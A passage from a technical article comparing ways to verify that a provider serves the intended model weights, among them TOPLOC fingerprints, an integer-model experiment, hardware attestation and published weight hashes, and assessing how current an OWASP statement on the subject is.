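| A provider runs an open-weight model for it | TOPLOC, if the provider records fingerprints; Sable, as an experiment, if the provider serves the integer version |
| It rents a closed model | Text comparisons; hardware attestation from the few providers that offer it |

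OWASP's statement is therefore still fair for a company that rents a leading closed model and wants cryptographic proof of each answer. It is out of date for open-weight models, although the operator has to assemble and maintain the tools itself.

Until proofs become practical, the provider of a closed model could at least publish a hash of its weights. After an incident, an auditor with access to the provider's servers could use the hash to check whether the weights there were the ones the provider had released.
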